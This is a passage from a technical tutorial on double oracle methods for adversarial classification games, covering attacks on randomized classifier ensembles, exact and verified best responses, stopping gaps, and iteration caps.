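
Let the surrogate loss be linear in the margin, which here is how far the relevant coordinate lies above zero. The expected surrogate loss is then −(x₁ + x₂)/2, and its gradient is (−1/2, −1/2) everywhere. The attack moves the point diagonally until it reaches the edge of the ball, where each coordinate is

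0.3 − 0.35/√2 ≈ 0.053.

Both classifiers are still right at (0.053, 0.053), so the attack returns an error of 0. A move of just over 0.3 along either axis would have made one classifier wrong, giving an error of 1/2.

The optimiser correctly found the maximum of the surrogate loss, at (0.053, 0.053). That loss is high when both classifiers are close to a mistake, whereas the zero-one loss counts only actual mistakes. The attack finds no error whenever the learner uses A between about 37.5 and 62.5 percent of the time, a range that includes the optimal mixture.

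A gradient attack that misses the best response can end a double oracle run in the first round. Suppose the learner's list contains A and B and the attacker's list contains only the unaltered point. Every entry in the table is 0, so every mixture is optimal. If the solver returns the even mixture, the attack moves along the diagonal, neither oracle finds an improvement, and the program stops with a value of 0 instead of 1/2. If the solver returns A alone, the attack beats A and then beats B in the next round. The table then contains both attacks, which leads to the right answer.

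In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove that for linear classifiers with two classes, each step of the averaged attack is the same as a step against some single linear classifier, which need not be in the mixture. In the example, that classifier checks whether x₁ + x₂ is above zero, and the attacker cannot fool it within a distance of 0.35.

They also showed how much this matters for real networks by training pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the method from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. Under the averaged attack, one mixture had an accuracy of 61.1 percent, about 15 points better than a single adversarially trained network. An attack designed for mixtures reduced it to 40.7 percent, 5 points worse than the single network. Under the better attack, the best policy was always to use the first network,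 which was adversarially trained. This removes the experimental support for that way of building a mixture, but it does not refute the theorem that some mixture beats any single classifier.

The averaged attack's error is largest when the classifiers' gradients point in different directions, which some training methods deliberately encourage. For an even mixture of three networks trained with one such method, accuracy was 43.4 percent under the averaged attack and 14.9 percent under the better attack. Double oracle also seeks diverse classifiers, so the averaged attack is likely to be least reliable there.

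### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to attack subsets of the classifiers. In the example, attacking A alone moves the point to (−0.05, 0.3), which scores 1/2 against the mixture. Attacking each of M classifiers alone requires about as many gradient computations as attacking all M together, plus extra work to score the results. The program can then try pairs or larger groups, but it cannot try them all, since even 20 classifiers have more than a million subsets.

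ARC, the attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed in 2022, is a greedy version of this idea. It goes through the classifiers from the most to the least probable, estimates the shortest path across each one's decision boundary, and adjusts δ in that direction. It keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that if all the classifiers classify the original input correctly and some permitted alteration fools at least one of them, ARC finds such an alteration, though not necessarily the best one. Their 2023 paper goes through the classifiers in random order instead, which lowered the measured accuracy of evenly weighted mixtures by a further 0.7 to 1.5 points.

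Attacking classifiers one at a time, as ARC does, has the opposite weakness. When the region that fools two classifiers at once is small, ARC can miss it and fool only one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues varied the angle between the boundaries of two linear classifiers and found that neither ARC nor the averaged attack was always better. Their 2025 attack tries to enlarge the set of fooled classifiers, and in their experiments it was better than existing attacks at fooling several at once. An oracle can run several of these attacks and return whichever result has the highest expected zero-one loss.

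Restarts help less than one might expect. With the linear surrogate, every run in the example ends at the same wrong point. About 6 percent of random starting points in the disc already fool one classifier, so a program that scores every point it visits would eventually find one. Such luck is very unlikely in an image with thousands of pixels. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the averaged attack with ten restarts, the mixture's measured accuracy rose from 61.1 to 63.0 percent. The restarts found points with a higher surrogate loss, but those points fooled the mixture slightly less often.

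Restarts do help when the surrogate is steep near the boundary. If we replace the linear loss in the example with log(1 + e^(−20m)), where m is the margin, the expected loss is about 0.30 at the diagonal point and 0.66 at (−0.05, 0.3). An attack that starts exactly at (0.3, 0.3) still follows the diagonal, because the two classifiers' gradients are equally strong. From a random start, one classifier has a smaller margin, so that classifier's gradient is stronger and the attack goes on to fool it.

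Reweighting the classifiers during the attack can have a similar effect, depending on which classifiers gain weight. Wang and colleagues alternate between changing the input and giving more weight to the classifiers it does not yet fool. This suits an attacker who wants to fool every classifier at once. In the example, where that is impossible, this method keeps the two weights equal and the point on the diagonal.

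*MORA*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, instead weights classifiers by how easy they are to attack. Its targets were deterministic ensembles, which combine all the classifiers' outputs. The attack left most of them with almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 while changing each pixel by at most 2 percent of its range. An attacker facing a random mixture should likewise concentrate on the classifiers it can fool when it cannot fool them all. Whichever weights the attack uses, the program should score the result with the learner's actual probabilities p, since the weights only serve to find candidates.

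The strongest attack may not produce the best training data. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained the second network of a mixture separately against ARC and against an averaged attack. The mixture trained against ARC was more robust on the training images but much less robust on test images. They suspect that ARC's examples do not generalise well. Double oracle should still use the strong attack to find the attacker's new strategy and measure the gap, but the learner's oracle can add examples from the averaged attack to its training data if they improve its results on held-out attacks.

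### Exact best responses for a few linear classifiers

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, show how to find an exact best response when the classifiers are linear. With n classifiers and k classes, there are at most kⁿ combinations of predictions, each corresponding to a region of the input space where the expected loss is constant. For linear classifiers these regions are convex, so a standard optimisation method can find the point in each region nearest to x. The best response is the nearest point in the reachable region with the highest loss.

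The two-classifier example has four regions. Both classifiers are right in the region that contains x. The regions where only A or only B is wrong are each 0.3 from x, and the region where both are wrong is about 0.424 from x. If the attacker can move x by at most 0.35, the highest loss it can reach is 1/2.

Five classifiers and three classes give 243 regions, which is manageable, but a mixture of 300 classifiers with two classes gives about 2 × 10^90. Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow, even with two classes. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* gives a short argument for the same conclusion. In that argument, the input is at the origin and each classifier checks the sign of θ·δ for its own weight vector θ. Finding the δ that fools the most classifiers is the same problem as finding the linear classifier that gets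 the most training examples right, with the vectors θ as the examples. That problem is known to be NP-hard.

For larger mixtures, Perdomo and Singer replace the zero-one loss with a "reverse hinge" loss, which equals the margin when a classifier is right and zero when it is wrong. The attacker minimises the weighted sum of this loss over the classifiers. For linear classifiers with two classes, this problem is convex, so projected gradient steps can get as close to the minimum as desired. If some permitted alteration fools every classifier, the minimum is zero and the method approaches a best response.

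The guarantee no longer holds if no alteration fools all the classifiers. This is the case in the two-classifier example, and the relaxation fails there too. The relaxation's weighted sum is 0.053 at the diagonal point and at least 0.060 wherever one classifier is wrong, so minimizing it leads to the diagonal point, which fools neither classifier.

Their experiments show how much less effective an attack can be when the oracle is weak. They trained five linear classifiers to tell apart the digits 0, 1 and 2, each on a different random quarter of the pixels. They then computed a mixture of attacks with a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which resembles the reweighting algorithm described earlier for a fixed list of classifiers. Against the attacks from the exact oracle, the best classifier for each image was right 16.8 percent of the time on average. Against those from the gradient oracle,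 it was right 52 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 55 percent from attacking the average of the five classifiers.

On five large image networks, the gradient oracle did much better than attacking the average, with 24.2 percent against 55 percent. Nobody can compute the exact best response for these networks, so it is unclear how far the oracle fell short of it. A designer can at least run the gradient oracle and an exact oracle on a small linear version of the problem to see how much their results differ.

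### Searching a whole box

Šilhavý's attacker can choose any point in a box, so it has no original input to start from. Its expected gain also jumps at every classifier's boundary. He compared three ways to search for the maximum:

- **Basin-hopping** makes random jumps and runs a local gradient search after each one.
- **Basin-hopping from a grid** first evaluates the gain on a grid and starts from the best points.
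- **Grid and local search** leaves out the random jumps and only runs L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient method for variables with upper and lower limits, from the best grid points.

Basin-hopping was slow because it evaluated the gain many times, and each evaluation had to run every classifier. The grid reduces this work because the program stores each classifier's outputs at the grid points. In each round, it runs only the newest classifier there and reweights the stored outputs by p.

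The third method was the fastest, so Šilhavý used it in his later experiments. On the two-dimensional linear problem, he measured its error against basin-hopping from a grid. The largest error in each run averaged 0.048 across runs and was at most 0.064, while the attacker can gain up to 10. He considered this negligible. However, basin-hopping can miss the maximum too, so the true errors may be larger. His runs stopped when neither player could improve by more than 0.05, so the search error alone could be as large as this tolerance.

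Like the simple discretization described earlier, the grid becomes too large when there are many features. With five features it has 10^10 points, so storing a yes-or-no answer at each point takes 1.25 gigabytes per classifier, and a run can produce hundreds of classifiers.

### The gap that the search missed

A more serious failure occurred on the one-dimensional linear problem, where the attacker gains the value of its point. The most valuable benign point is at 1.5512166, and the learner used decision trees of depth 3. The attacker's search found a point just above the benign one, at 1.5512428, and a tree then separated the two with a cut at 1.5512300. In the next round, the search found only a point just below the benign one, at 1.5512155.

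The learner then found a tree that rejected everything from 1.4336 to 1.5512165 and everything above 1.5512300. This left a gap 0.0000135 wide around the benign point, so the tree raised no false alarm there. The attacker's best response was in this gap, but the grid search missed it because the grid points were about 0.1 apart, more than 7,000 times the width of the gap. The local search could not find it either, because the slope on either side gives no indication of the gap.

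The run ended after 169 rounds with a value of 1.052. Since no mixture of trees can have a worst-case loss below the game's true value of 1.396, the search must have missed an attack that causes a loss at least 0.344 higher than the one it found.

However, the attacker's search may have been poor even if the final value is at or above the true one, because a weak learner raises the value and can hide the effect of a weak attacker.

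Šilhavý fixed the problem by adding the benign points to those the search always checks. The same experiment then ended at 1.396 after 41 rounds. In other problems too, if the designer knows where strong attacks are likely to be, the oracle should check those places directly in every round.

### Inputs and classifiers without useful gradients

Decision trees have no useful gradient, because their output is constant between cuts. The constant output also makes an exact search possible when there are few features. In one dimension, a tree of depth 3 has at most seven cuts, so 100 trees divide the line into at most 701 intervals. Checking the best point in each interval, however narrow, would have found the gap that Šilhavý's search missed. With more features, the cuts form a grid of boxes. The same 700 cuts make about 123,000 boxes if they are spread evenly over two features, and about 56 billion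 if they are spread over five.

When gradients are misleading, or there are too many boxes to check, the oracle can use an attack that needs only the classifiers' outputs, like the one that exposed the MNIST network's weakness. Such attacks usually need many more evaluations.

Small gradient steps are impossible when inputs are discrete, such as the words of a message. If a spammer can replace up to three words in a 20-word message and each word has five substitutes, there are 147,351 possible messages, and the oracle can test them all. For longer messages it has to search, for example by repeatedly making the single replacement that raises the expected loss most. This greedy search can fail in the same way as the gradient attack, when no single replacement fools any classifier but two together would.

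Sometimes the problem's structure allows an exact answer without listing every option, as with the knapsack oracle that Černý and colleagues used in their road games. Few classifiers have such a structure, so for text or software the attacker's oracle will usually be a heuristic. The designer then needs small test cases with known answers to judge how far the oracle's answers fall short of the best response.

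## Deciding when to stop: the gap and what it proves

If the oracles are exact, a small gap proves that both mixtures are close to optimal. But when the oracles are a gradient attack and a trained network, the measured gap can be far smaller than the true one, so a small measured gap proves little unless there is a bound on the oracles' errors.

### Two losses that enclose the value

Let a* be the attacker's best response to the learner's mixture p, and c* the learner's best response to the attacker's mixture q. Write L⁺ for L(p, a*), the learner's worst-case loss, and L⁻ for L(c*, q), the lowest loss that any classifier has against q. The value V of the full game lies between them:

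L⁻ ≤ V ≤ L⁺.

A learner who plays p loses at most L⁺ on average, whatever the attacker does. V is the lowest average loss the learner can guarantee, so it cannot exceed L⁺. Similarly, an attacker who plays q causes an average loss of at least L⁻, whatever the learner does. V is also the highest average loss the attacker can guarantee, so it cannot be below L⁻.

To see that a small gap gives an epsilon-equilibrium, split the gap at the current expected loss:

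L⁺ − L⁻ = [L⁺ − L(p, q)] + [L(p, q) − L⁻].

The first bracket is the most that the attacker can gain by changing strategy, and the second is the most that the learner can gain. Neither is negative, so if they add up to at most epsilon, neither player can gain more than epsilon. In the 0.3-equilibrium between the company and the intruder, for example, L⁺ is 1.5 and L⁻ is 1.2, and the intruder could gain the whole 0.3 by changing strategy.

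This proof holds even if p and q come from different rounds, so a program can keep the learner's mixture with the lowest L⁺ so far and the attacker's mixture with the highest L⁻ so far, and stop when their gap is small enough. In the hand-worked run, the learner's mixture from round 4 and the attacker's from round 5 have a gap of 0.005, compared with 0.018 for the round 5 pair. The gap between the best mixtures so far also never rises.

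The bounds still hold under a false-positive limit F, which adds μf(c) − μF to the learner's side of the gap, as shown earlier. An optimal mixture has a false-positive rate of at most F, so the extra terms cannot raise its total, and the result is still a lower bound on V.

Programs for finite games traditionally stop when neither list grows. Adam and colleagues replaced this rule with the gap because it is more general (if neither list grows, the gap is zero) and because it measures how good the current mixtures are. In an infinite game, a program using the old rule may never stop, since an oracle can keep finding slightly better points forever.

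### The convergence theorem

The theorem by Adam and colleagues covers games with a continuous loss and compact strategy sets, and assumes exact oracles. It has three cases:

- **Finite game, epsilon zero:** the loop finds an exact equilibrium in finitely many rounds.
- **Infinite game, epsilon zero:** the loop may run forever. Its mixtures then have at least one convergent subsequence, and the limit of every such subsequence is an equilibrium.
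- **Infinite game, epsilon above zero:** the loop ends in finitely many rounds with an epsilon-equilibrium whose mixtures have finite supports.

The finite case is simple. Every round that leaves a gap adds at least one new strategy, and the game has only finitely many.

The infinite cases use weak convergence, meaning that the average of every continuous function under the mixtures approaches its average under the limit. Suppose an attacker always plays 0.3, then always 0.21, then always 0.201, and so on. These mixtures converge weakly to always playing 0.2, although none of them plays 0.2. Kroupa and Votroubek use the Wasserstein, or earth mover's, distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one mixture into another. A measure that only compares the probabilities of exact points would put every mixture in the sequence at the maximum distance from the limit.

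The proof for infinite games works by following a run that never stops:

1. **Select a subsequence** of rounds in which the learner's mixtures converge to some p, the attacker's mixtures to some q and the attacker's best responses to some attack a. Compactness guarantees that such a subsequence exists.
2. **Use the lists.** Once an attack is on the list, every later restricted solution keeps its loss at or below v. In the limit, no listed attack causes a loss above L(p, q). The attack a is a limit of listed attacks, so by continuity it doesn't either.
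3. **Use the oracle.** Each response was the best one available in its round, so in the limit no permitted attack does better against p than a does.
4. **Combine the two.** No permitted attack causes a loss above L(p, q). The same argument for the learner shows that p and q form an equilibrium and that the gap shrinks to zero along the subsequence.

If epsilon is above zero, the gap must eventually fall below it, so the run stops. If the run continued forever, it would add infinitely many attacks from a bounded space. Some new attack would then have to be very close to one already listed, and it could do only slightly better than that one.

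Step 2 requires attacks to stay on the list, so a program that deletes strategies to save memory, as Aung and colleagues' does, loses the guarantee even if its oracles are exact.

The theorem guarantees that the loop ends but gives no rate. If the loss has a known maximum slope, the crowding argument does limit the number of rounds, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks steadily, even in finite games, and it gives no useful bound on the size of the supports. A mixture can have no more strategies than its list, but the list can grow in every round. In one of Adam and colleagues' test games, a player's mixture settled on just four points, which the theorem does not predict.

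### More players and unbounded weights

A mail provider may face both spammers, who want to reach many people, and phishers, who want to reach a few particular ones. Because their goals differ, the game then has three players. Kroupa and Votroubek prove that the loop still ends with an epsilon-equilibrium for any finite number of players and any continuous payoffs, again assuming exact oracles. In 100 random five-player games with polynomial payoffs, the loop took about 5 rounds and 0.78 seconds on average to reach an epsilon of 0.01.

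Their version stops when no single player can gain more than epsilon. In a two-player zero-sum game, this test is looser than requiring the gap to be at most epsilon. If each player can gain 0.01, their strategies pass at an epsilon of 0.01, although the gap is 0.02. General games also lack a single value to enclose, because a player can have different payoffs in different equilibria.

Unbounded network weights break the theorem's other assumption, that the strategy sets are compact. Best responses, convergent subsequences and an equilibrium may then not exist. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Games with Non-compact Strategy Sets* proves that if one player's set is compact, the key conditions for an equilibrium and for best responses are equivalent. This applies when the attacker can move each image only a fixed distance but the learner's weights are unbounded. The thesis also discusses a possible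 convergence proof, but capping the weights is simpler.

The stopping test needs neither compactness nor continuity. If L⁺ and L⁻ are correct and close together, the mixtures are close to optimal, even with the zero-one loss. But if compactness or continuity fails, the loop is no longer guaranteed to bring L⁺ and L⁻ close together.

### When the oracles fall short

Suppose that the attack finds an altered input with a loss α below the true worst case, and that training finds a classifier with a loss β above the true best response. Neither α nor β can be negative. The program then computes

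measured gap = (L⁺ − α) − (L⁻ + β) = true gap − α − β.

The true gap is therefore the measured gap plus the two errors. If the designer knows only upper limits on the errors, the true gap is at most the measured gap plus those limits. For example, if the measured gap is 0.01 and the errors are at most 0.04 and 0.03, the true gap is at most 0.08.

Both errors lower the measured gap, so bad oracles make an unfinished run look finished. In the example with one point and two classifiers, the averaged gradient attack found nothing against the even mixture, so the measured gap was zero even though the true gap was 1/2.

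The measured gap can be negative. If the current expected loss is 1.2, the attack finds only 1.1 and training gets only as low as 1.3, the measured gap is −0.2. The true gap is never negative, so the two oracles' errors must add up to at least 0.2. A program that falls back on the listed strategies when an oracle fails will show a gap of zero here. It should also log the original figure, because a negative gap is evidence that an oracle has failed.

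If training fails to find the best classifier, the learner may miss a better mixture, but the worst-case loss of its current mixture is still L⁺. An attack search that misses the strongest attack leads the operator to believe the mixture is safer than it is, so limited computing time should usually go to the attack first.

### Why the attack cannot bound its own error

An attack that finds a loss of 0.3 proves that the worst-case loss is at least 0.3. It does not prove that every other permitted alteration gives a loss of 0.3 or less, because it has tried only a few hundred of them.

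For some functions, the gradient limits how much higher the loss could be elsewhere in the ball. If the loss were concave in the input, it could rise from the current point by at most the length of the gradient times the distance moved. With a gradient of length 0.01 and a ball of radius 0.35, no point is more than 0.7 away, so the error would be at most 0.007. But a neural network's loss is not concave in its input, so a zero gradient shows only that the loss is flat at that point. The loss may be higher elsewhere in the ball.

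Restarting the search doesn't solve this problem. If each restart finds the highest peak with probability s, n restarts all miss it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, but nobody knows s. In the run where Šilhavý's search missed the narrow gap around a benign point, a random point would have landed in that gap about once in 740,000 tries, so even if a thousand restarts had all given the same answer, it would almost certainly have been wrong.

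Training has the same problem in reverse, because a trained network's loss is only an upper bound on the best-response loss. For convex problems, such as training a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the dual problem gives a lower bound. For networks, the only lower bound always available is zero, which is of little use when the value of the game is well above zero.

### Verified upper bounds

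A sound test needs a number that provably lies at or above L⁺. One general way to compute it is branch and bound, which Votroubek (2026), in *Algorithms and Iterative Methods for Infinite Games*, uses as the best-response oracle for most of his test games. For an attacker who maximises the loss, it works as follows:

1. **Split** the permitted set into smaller regions.
2. **Bound** each region by replacing the loss with a simpler function that is nowhere below it and is easy to maximise.
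3. **Discard** every region whose bound is no higher than a loss that the search has already found at some actual point.
4. **Repeat** on the remaining regions until their highest bound is close enough to the highest loss found.

The final difference between the two numbers is a proven limit on α, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In a robotics problem, Votroubek's method finds optimal solutions for arms with up to ten degrees of freedom, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers.

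The stopping test needs only the bound, which can take much less computation than the strategy that attains it. Votroubek solved a security game with two attackers and two defenders by a different method, which computes increasingly tight bounds from increasingly large convex programs. The payoffs converged within 3 seconds, but recovering the strategies took 6 minutes.

For neural networks, specialised verifiers check whether any permitted alteration of an image changes the predicted class. They prove that none does, find one that does, or run out of time. Solving this problem exactly is NP-complete even for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, so timeouts are unavoidable on large networks.

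Verification has an active research community but no settled method. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams whose tools ran on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers used hardware of equal cost and common file formats for networks and properties. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes the field as highly diverse because methods use a broad range of techniques and networks differ in architecture. A designer should therefore try several verifiers on the networks that need verifying before relying on one.

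An image on which the verifier times out has to count as an error. Suppose the learner uses a single classifier on 1,000 images and the attack fools it on 300. Of the other 700, the verifier proves 640 safe, finds a successful alteration for 10 and runs out of time on 50. The worst-case error is then between 0.31 and 0.36. If the best response to q has an error of 0.29, the true gap is between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with an estimate of 0.01 from the attack alone.

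Mixtures are harder to verify. The simplest method checks each classifier separately and adds up the probabilities of those that fail. The sum is an upper bound on the worst case, but it can be too high because a move that fools one classifier may not fool another. In the two-classifier example, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once, so the sum is 1 while the true worst case is 1/2. Proving 1/2 requires showing that no permitted move fools both.

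With more classifiers, the program can run this check on every pair. If the attacker can never fool two at once, the worst-case error on that image is at most the highest probability assigned to any single classifier. Ten classifiers need 45 checks per image and 300 need 44,850, and each check involves two networks. This amount of computation is another reason to shorten the learner's list before certifying it.

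A practical compromise is to run the gradient attack in every round and the verifier only when the measured gap is below epsilon. If the verifier finds an alteration that the attack missed, the program adds it to the attacker's list and continues. Skoumal examined both kinds of tool for double oracle with neural networks in *Combining verification methods and adversarial sample generation with game-theoretic frameworks*. The projected gradient attack made the loop much faster, but a new bottleneck then appeared.

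Even a perfect verifier certifies only the attacker's side. For networks, we can usually prove only an upper bound on the mixture's worst-case loss. We can't rule out that another mixture could do much better, because nobody can bound β.

### A guarantee that allows for sampling error

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) proves a stopping guarantee for a game in which the program can only estimate losses from samples. Rangers divide a fixed amount of patrol effort among the cells of a park, and poachers set snares in them. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise from random numbers step by step, predicts the number of snares in each cell. The prediction may be wrong, so the attacker in this game is an imaginary adversary who picks the worst distribution of snares within a fixed KL divergence of it. (KL divergence measures how far one probability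 distribution departs from another.)

Ordinary double oracle doesn't fit this game because its mixtures are finite lists of points, and the KL divergence between such a list and a continuous distribution is undefined. The paper's method, DiffOracle, therefore treats a whole distribution of snares as one pure strategy. Because KL divergence is convex, a mixture of permitted distributions is also permitted, so this change doesn't alter the rangers' optimal mixture.

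If the rangers' loss L(p, z) is the amount by which the wildlife falls short of a maximum M, the attacker's best response to the patrol mixture p is to multiply the model's probability of each snare pattern z by e^(γL(p, z)) and rescale the results to sum to 1. A larger γ allows a larger departure from the model. For example, if there are two patterns with probabilities of 50 percent each and losses of 1 and 2, γ = 1 changes their probabilities to about 27 and 73 percent.

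The difficulty is drawing samples from this distribution. DiffOracle uses a method called twisted sequential Monte Carlo:

1. **Start** with N sets of random numbers, called particles.
2. **Predict** the snare pattern that each particle will become.
3. **Remove some noise**, using the gradient of the loss at the predicted pattern to push the particle towards more harmful patterns.
4. **Reweight** the particles to correct for the push, and draw a new set in proportion to the weights.
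5. **Repeat** from line 2 until no noise is left.

This resembles a gradient attack, but the mean squared error of an estimated loss is at most C′M²/N for some constant C′, so more samples reliably reduce it. The rangers' oracle then finds the patrol with the lowest average loss on the samples, and a linear program solves the restricted game as usual.

The theorem assumes that each extra hour of patrol in a cell brings less benefit than the last, so that the rangers' problem is convex and a solver can find its optimum. It also assumes that snare numbers are bounded. In round i, the program draws

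N = C M² (i + 1)² i^(1+κ) / ε²

samples from each distribution, rounded up, where C = 16C′ and κ is any number above zero. The table has (i + 1)² entries in that round. By Chebyshev's inequality, this N limits the chance that a given entry is wrong by ε/4 or more to 1/[(i + 1)² i^(1+κ)]. The chance that any entry is that wrong is then at most 1/i^(1+κ). These chances have a finite sum over all rounds, so with probability one only finitely many rounds have such a large error.

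The program stops when the measured gap is between −2ε and 2ε and the round number exceeds 1/(16π), where π is the permitted probability of failure. The result is a 4ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − π. Half of the 4ε comes from the stopping test, and the other half covers two sampling errors of up to ε each. Chebyshev's bound on the probability of an error is 16 times smaller for an error of ε than for one of ε/4, which explains the minimum number of rounds. A failure probability of 1 percent requires at least 7 rounds.

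The test has a lower limit because sampling errors can make the measured gap too large or too small. A gap far below zero shows that the estimates are too noisy to justify stopping, but it would pass a test that only required a gap below 2ε.

The printed proof is weak here because it bounds the error in a round fixed in advance, while the program uses the same samples to decide when to stop. Adding up the chances of a large error over every possible last round gives roughly the stated probability if κ is at least 1, but not if κ is close to zero. Raising κ from near zero to 1 makes the number of samples grow with about the fourth power of the round number instead of the third.

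The theorem's guarantee does not cover the experiments, in which the program drew 500 samples in each of 30 rounds. Under the theorem, even with κ close to zero, round 30 would need about 7,200 times as many samples per distribution as round 1. The constant C′ is also unknown, so a user cannot calculate the required number. The wildlife formula also breaks the assumption of diminishing returns. It sets a cell's wildlife to zero when poaching is heavy enough, so the first hours of patrol there may achieve nothing and later ones a great deal.

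DiffOracle still performed well in tests on synthetic data and on records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, each with two patrol budgets. The measure was regret, the difference between the best possible result against the true poaching and the result of the chosen mixture. Compared with optimising for the diffusion model's prediction alone, DiffOracle reduced average regret by 62 to 74 percent and the highest regret by 59 to 79 percent.

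It is more informative to compare DiffOracle with simple alternation, which switches between improving one patrol and sampling the worst distribution for it, without keeping lists. DiffOracle had lower average and worst-case regret in all four settings and varied less between runs, though the paper gives no percentages for this comparison in its text. Some of the advantage may come from DiffOracle's use of a linear program to optimise its probabilities, rather than from its search for best responses, because the alternating method combined five separate runs with equal probabilities.

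For classifiers, the useful part is how DiffOracle handles noise. It adds the sampling error to ε, and any program that estimates losses from random samples should do the same. The 4ε guarantee assumes convexity, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

### Choosing epsilon

Epsilon limits how much better any other mixture could be, so the designer should set it according to how much improvement would justify more computing. If nobody would pay for another week of training to lower the error rate by half a percentage point, an epsilon of 0.005 is small enough. But to show, for example, that trees have a lower game value than networks, the designer has to run both games until their intervals from L⁻ to L⁺ no longer overlap.

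Šilhavý set his tolerance of 0.05 at 0.5 percent of the attacker's maximum gain. This rule is easy to apply to a new problem, but it can be coarse when the value is low. The tolerance is about 4 percent of the value on his one-dimensional linear problem and about 12 percent on the four-dimensional problem with two maxima. It also applied to each player separately, so the measured gap could be as large as 0.1. If we add the largest search error he measured, 0.064, the true gap could be about 0.16 before counting any error in training.

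Kroupa and Votroubek set epsilon to 0.01 and 0.001, which made sense because their games were small enough for reliable oracles. An epsilon of zero is impractical even in a finite game, since linear-programming solvers typically work to a tolerance of about one millionth.

The number of images also limits how small a gap is useful. An error rate of 30 percent on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so closing the gap to 0.001 adds almost no information about the error rate on new images.

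Before fixing epsilon, the designer should run a much stronger attack on a few mixtures from early rounds to see how much the usual attack misses. If the usual attack typically misses 0.02, lowering epsilon from 0.02 to 0.005 reduces the likely true gap only from about 0.04 to 0.025, even if training is perfect. The computation for the extra rounds would probably be better used on a stronger attack.

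## What can be claimed when the iteration cap is reached

Each round trains a classifier and attacks a mixture, which is slow enough with deep networks that many runs will reach the iteration cap before the gap closes. The *DO-GAN* experiments took 25 minutes per round, and at that pace about 400 rounds fit in a week. Later rounds take longer because attack time grows with the number of classifiers in the mixture. If that number grows steadily, doubling the cap roughly quadruples the total attack time.

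With exact oracles, a capped run still encloses the value of the game, but the two bounds may be far apart.

### Why no cap is safe in general

In a finite game, double oracle cannot take more rounds than the total number of strategies, but some games come close to that limit. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which one player picks a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. In equilibrium, both players use all 2^k strings, so double oracle has to list them all, which is more than a million if k is 20. An approximate equilibrium is much easier to find, because the number of rounds it takes is proportional to 1/epsilon, however long the string is.

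In continuous games whose equilibria all have infinite support, no cap is high enough for an exact solution. For any epsilon above zero, the convergence theorem of Adam and colleagues guarantees that the loop ends but does not bound the number of rounds. *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* (2025) extends this guarantee to approximate oracles when one player has finitely many strategies, with a final tolerance of epsilon plus the two oracles' errors. It also gives no bound that a designer could use as a cap.

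Zhang and Sandholm's main results show that a larger epsilon does not always help. In their simplest example, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 2^k − 1. The player with the bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one, and a tie scores nothing. Both players should pick the largest number. But if both lists start with 0, the best response is 1, then 2, then 3, and so on through the whole range. The gap stays at 4 until the lists include the largest number. The value of the restricted game is 0 in every round, which is also the true value, so a steady value does not mean that a run is nearly finished.

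They prove exponential lower bounds for two classes of sequential games, with different assumptions about ties:

- **Partially observable games**, in which players act over several steps without seeing everything. The number game belongs here if the players choose their numbers bit by bit. The starting strategies are random, and no assumption about ties is necessary, because every round has only one restricted equilibrium and one best response for each player.
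- **Tree-form games**, in which each position has only one possible history. For zero-sum games of this kind, the proof assumes the least favourable starting strategies, restricted equilibria and best responses, and it covers only tolerances below 2/k. It also requires the program to add responses that do not improve on v, which the loop described earlier leaves out.

These results do not settle how many rounds a classifier game needs, because each player in a classifier game makes only one choice, and nobody has built such a counterexample from realistic classifiers. The number of rounds in a classifier game can also depend on how training breaks ties between best responses. Suppose an intruder chooses a transfer size of up to 10 gigabytes, in multiples of 0.01, and the defender stops any transfer that reaches a threshold, with no penalty for false alarms. Against a transfer of 9.99, every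 threshold up to 9.99 is a best response. If training always returns the highest one, the intruder reduces the transfer by 0.01 at a time and the run takes about 2,000 rounds, compared with about 20 if training puts the threshold halfway between zero and the transfer size.

Double oracle usually needs far fewer rounds than the worst case. Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds are typically enough, even in very large games. Šilhavý's classifier runs ranged from fewer than ten rounds to more than 400. A cap of a few hundred rounds is therefore a reasonable first choice, but the designer still has to check the gap at the end.

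### Which mixture to return

The latest mixtures can be worse than the first ones. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a game of three strategies per player, given here as the learner's loss:

| Loss | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Classifier 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

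Each list starts with the player's first strategy. Each player can gain 1 by switching to its second, so the gap is 2. In round 2 both make that switch, and each could then gain 2 by switching to its third, so the gap rises to 4. If the cap were two rounds, a program that returned the latest mixture would leave the learner with a worst-case loss of 2 instead of 1. In a larger version with nine strategies, the gap rises in every round except the last.

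The program should therefore save every mixture with its bound and return the learner's mixture with the lowest worst-case loss L⁺. The attacker's mixture only supplies the lower bound L⁻, so it can come from a different round. The hand-worked run shows the difference:

| Round | L⁺ | L⁻ | Gap of this round's pair | Gap of the best pair so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | −1 | 1.125 | 1 |
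| 3 | −0.219 | −1.833 | 1.615 | 0.781 |
| 4 | −0.480 | −0.550 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
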